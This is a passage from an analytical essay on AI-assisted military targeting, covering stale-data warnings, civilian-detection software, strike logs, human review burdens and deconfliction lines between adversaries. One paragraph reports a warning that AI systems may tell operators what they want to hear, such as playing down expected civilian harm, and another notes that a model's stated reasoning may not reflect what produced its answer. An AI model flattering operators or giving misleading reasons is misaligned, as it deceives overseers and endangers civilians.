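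Showing reviewers the age of the data makes outdated records easier to notice. Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025), an opinion piece, proposes displays that show when sensors were last updated and what remains unverified. But reviewers could start to ignore warnings if there are too many. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 records, ten are dangerously out of date. A warning on every record with an image over a year old might mark 400, including all ten, so 39 out of 40 warnings would be false alarms. A warning that appears only when a newer image shows a change might mark 50 and catch eight. Reviewers would be more likely to take it seriously, but two of the ten dangerous records would go unmarked.

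In the Minab case, commanders saw warnings and went ahead with some strikes, according to CNN's sources. When a strike can be delayed, the software could block the order until a named person has responded to the warning.

A display could also show the reasons against a strike, such as sightings that conflict with the recommendation. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that AI systems may tell operators what they want to hear, for example by playing down expected civilian harm. A system with that fault would write a weak case against its own recommendation. Having a person or a separately built model write the case would help, though it takes longer.

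### Software that looks for civilians

In 2025 Palantir engineers demonstrated software that searches within a set distance of a proposed target for schools, hospitals, homes and other civilian sites. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* reports that the software always checks the American no-strike list. Because that list can be out of date, users can add other sources, including phone locations, recent photographs and social media posts. AI tools scan this material for signs of people, and staff confirm or reject the results.

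Checking for civilians near a target could correct an estimate of harm that the first strike has made obsolete. But users choose how far the check searches, which sources it uses and how often it runs. A search around the quarry at 14:00 might not have covered the house in the village. To help during a chain of strikes, the check would have to run for each new target and again after each strike on the same target. Neighbours running towards a burning truck may still not appear in any data for some time, and people whose phones are dead won't appear in phone data at all. Data on the location of civilians' phones could also be used to find targets.

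The functions that Palantir added to Maven after Minab check the intelligence behind a target, but only in records they can access. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco's first recommendation is better access to data, followed by copying the units that use these systems best and deploying the systems in real operations. All three are meant to widen use of the systems and none limits strikes, but better access to data could give reviewers a second source. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco also see an opportunity to shorten the 72-hour planning cycle for air strikes. A shorter cycle would let the results of one strike shape the next plan sooner and leave less time to question those results.

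### Logs and the power to stop

A log of which recommendations came from AI lets staff find a chain of strikes and prevent the next strike, though it can't stop the one it records. For this, each entry would have to include the earlier strike that prompted the recommendation, the data used, and the person who approved it. Investigators could then measure *r*, the number of further strikes each strike produces. Small Wars Journal calls for logs that nobody can alter. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also want systems to preserve readable traces of their reasoning, although a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer.

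Automatic logging takes little of an officer's time. The greater obstacle is that commanders have a reason to resist it, since the log may show that they ignored a warning.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways also propose updating Directive 3000.09 to make one named person accountable for each engagement. In a chain of ten strikes, that could mean ten officers are each accountable for one strike, so someone would need to be accountable for the whole series.

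Small Wars Journal argues that forces should settle in advance who may switch off a faulty system and how staff will carry on by hand. Carrying on by hand gets harder as the software replaces staff. A targeting cell of 20 that uses software to do work that once took 2,000 people can't do the same work by hand, so a commander who switches the software off must accept far fewer strikes.

### When waiting costs more than it saves

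David Deptula, a retired general who led American air operations early in the war in Afghanistan, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that restrictive rules once made the United States pass up a chance to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar. He asks how many people died as a result. Lowrance and colleagues raise the same objection about a large war, in which software might detect thousands of targets in a short time. If an analyst must inspect every detection, a backlog will form, and some targets will escape or attack before they can be struck.

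The chance of losing a target during a pause depends on how long the target stays in one place. The figures in the table are based on the assumption that a target is equally likely to leave at any moment.

| Target and average time before it leaves | Lost in a 5-minute pause | Lost in a 30-minute pause |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile launcher, 10 minutes | 39% | 95% |
| Command vehicle, 2 hours | 4% | 22% |
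| Headquarters building, 30 days | 0.01% | 0.07% |

The objection is strongest for an immediate threat, such as a missile in flight or a launcher that has survived a first strike and can reach friendly troops. Despite criticizing Patriot, Hawley accepts that a mass missile attack would overwhelm human operators and make a high degree of automation necessary. The objection is weakest for a building, and for a follow-on strike on someone whose main link to the enemy is having been near the last target. In many other cases, a drone can keep following the target while staff check it, if the force can spare one.

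Waiting can also be safer than it looks. In 2010 Houston Cantwell, then an F-16 pilot, saw an American convoy in Afghanistan come under fire from buildings in a town. The rules allowed him to bomb the buildings, but he and his wingman held back because the fire wasn't hitting anything and the bombs would have destroyed other buildings nearby. A gunship arrived 15 minutes later and destroyed the firing positions. If vehicles had been exploding, 15 minutes would have been far too long to wait.

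Rosen and Anderson-Samways want people to review every AI-generated target carefully at every stage of the targeting cycle. At three minutes for each of four stages, 1,000 targets would take 200 hours. There is time for that when the targets are buildings on a list drawn up weeks ahead, but for mobile launchers it would produce the queue that Lowrance and colleagues describe. Lowrance and colleagues instead propose a controller that reduces human checks when the software's confidence is high and the commander accepts more risk, though a person still makes the final decision on every target.

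The software's confidence score is a poor guide after an explosion. Lowrance and colleagues themselves note that image classifiers make mistakes when a scene doesn't resemble their training data. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) advises commanders to watch for such changes of setting. A street full of smoke and running people is probably such a change, yet the score may stay high. An old label in a database doesn't lower the score either. A controller could therefore always require a human check near a recent strike, unless the target is about to fire.

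### Lines between adversaries

A direct line lets an adversary ask whether a strike was deliberate, or warn that it hit the wrong people, before the next one lands. The line between the American-led coalition in Syria and Russia, Syria's ally, was severely tested on 17 September 2016, when coalition aircraft attacked Syrian government forces near Dayr az-Zawr for about an hour after mistaking them for Islamic State fighters. After investigators interviewed more than 70 people, CENTCOM attributed the mistake partly to the compressed timeline of a dynamic strike, according to Air University's *US Air Forces Central Command Completes Dayr Az Zawr Investigation*.

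Russian officers called the line during the attack but waited for their usual contact, and 27 minutes passed before they delivered the message. In that time the coalition carried out 15 of its 37 strikes. It stopped within minutes of getting the message. AI had no known part in these strikes, but faster targeting would allow more strikes during the same delay. Someone who can halt the strikes at once should therefore always be on duty to answer the line. The risk is that an enemy can lie to protect a real target, though keeping each halt short and fixed in length would limit what the enemy gains.

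### What states have agreed

Governments have made only general commitments on military AI. The United States launched a political declaration in 2023 that more than 50 states have endorsed. It calls for training to reduce automation bias, methods that defence staff can audit, and the ability to deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on military AI in December 2024, which affirms that international law applies to the technology.

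A separate series of summits, REAIM, deals with responsible military AI. About 60 countries backed its "Blueprint for Action" in Seoul in September 2024. At the next summit, in A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed the declaration, and the United States and China were not among them.

None of these texts is legally binding, and none appears to require a new approval or identification after the first strike. For now, each country would have to set such rules in its own orders.
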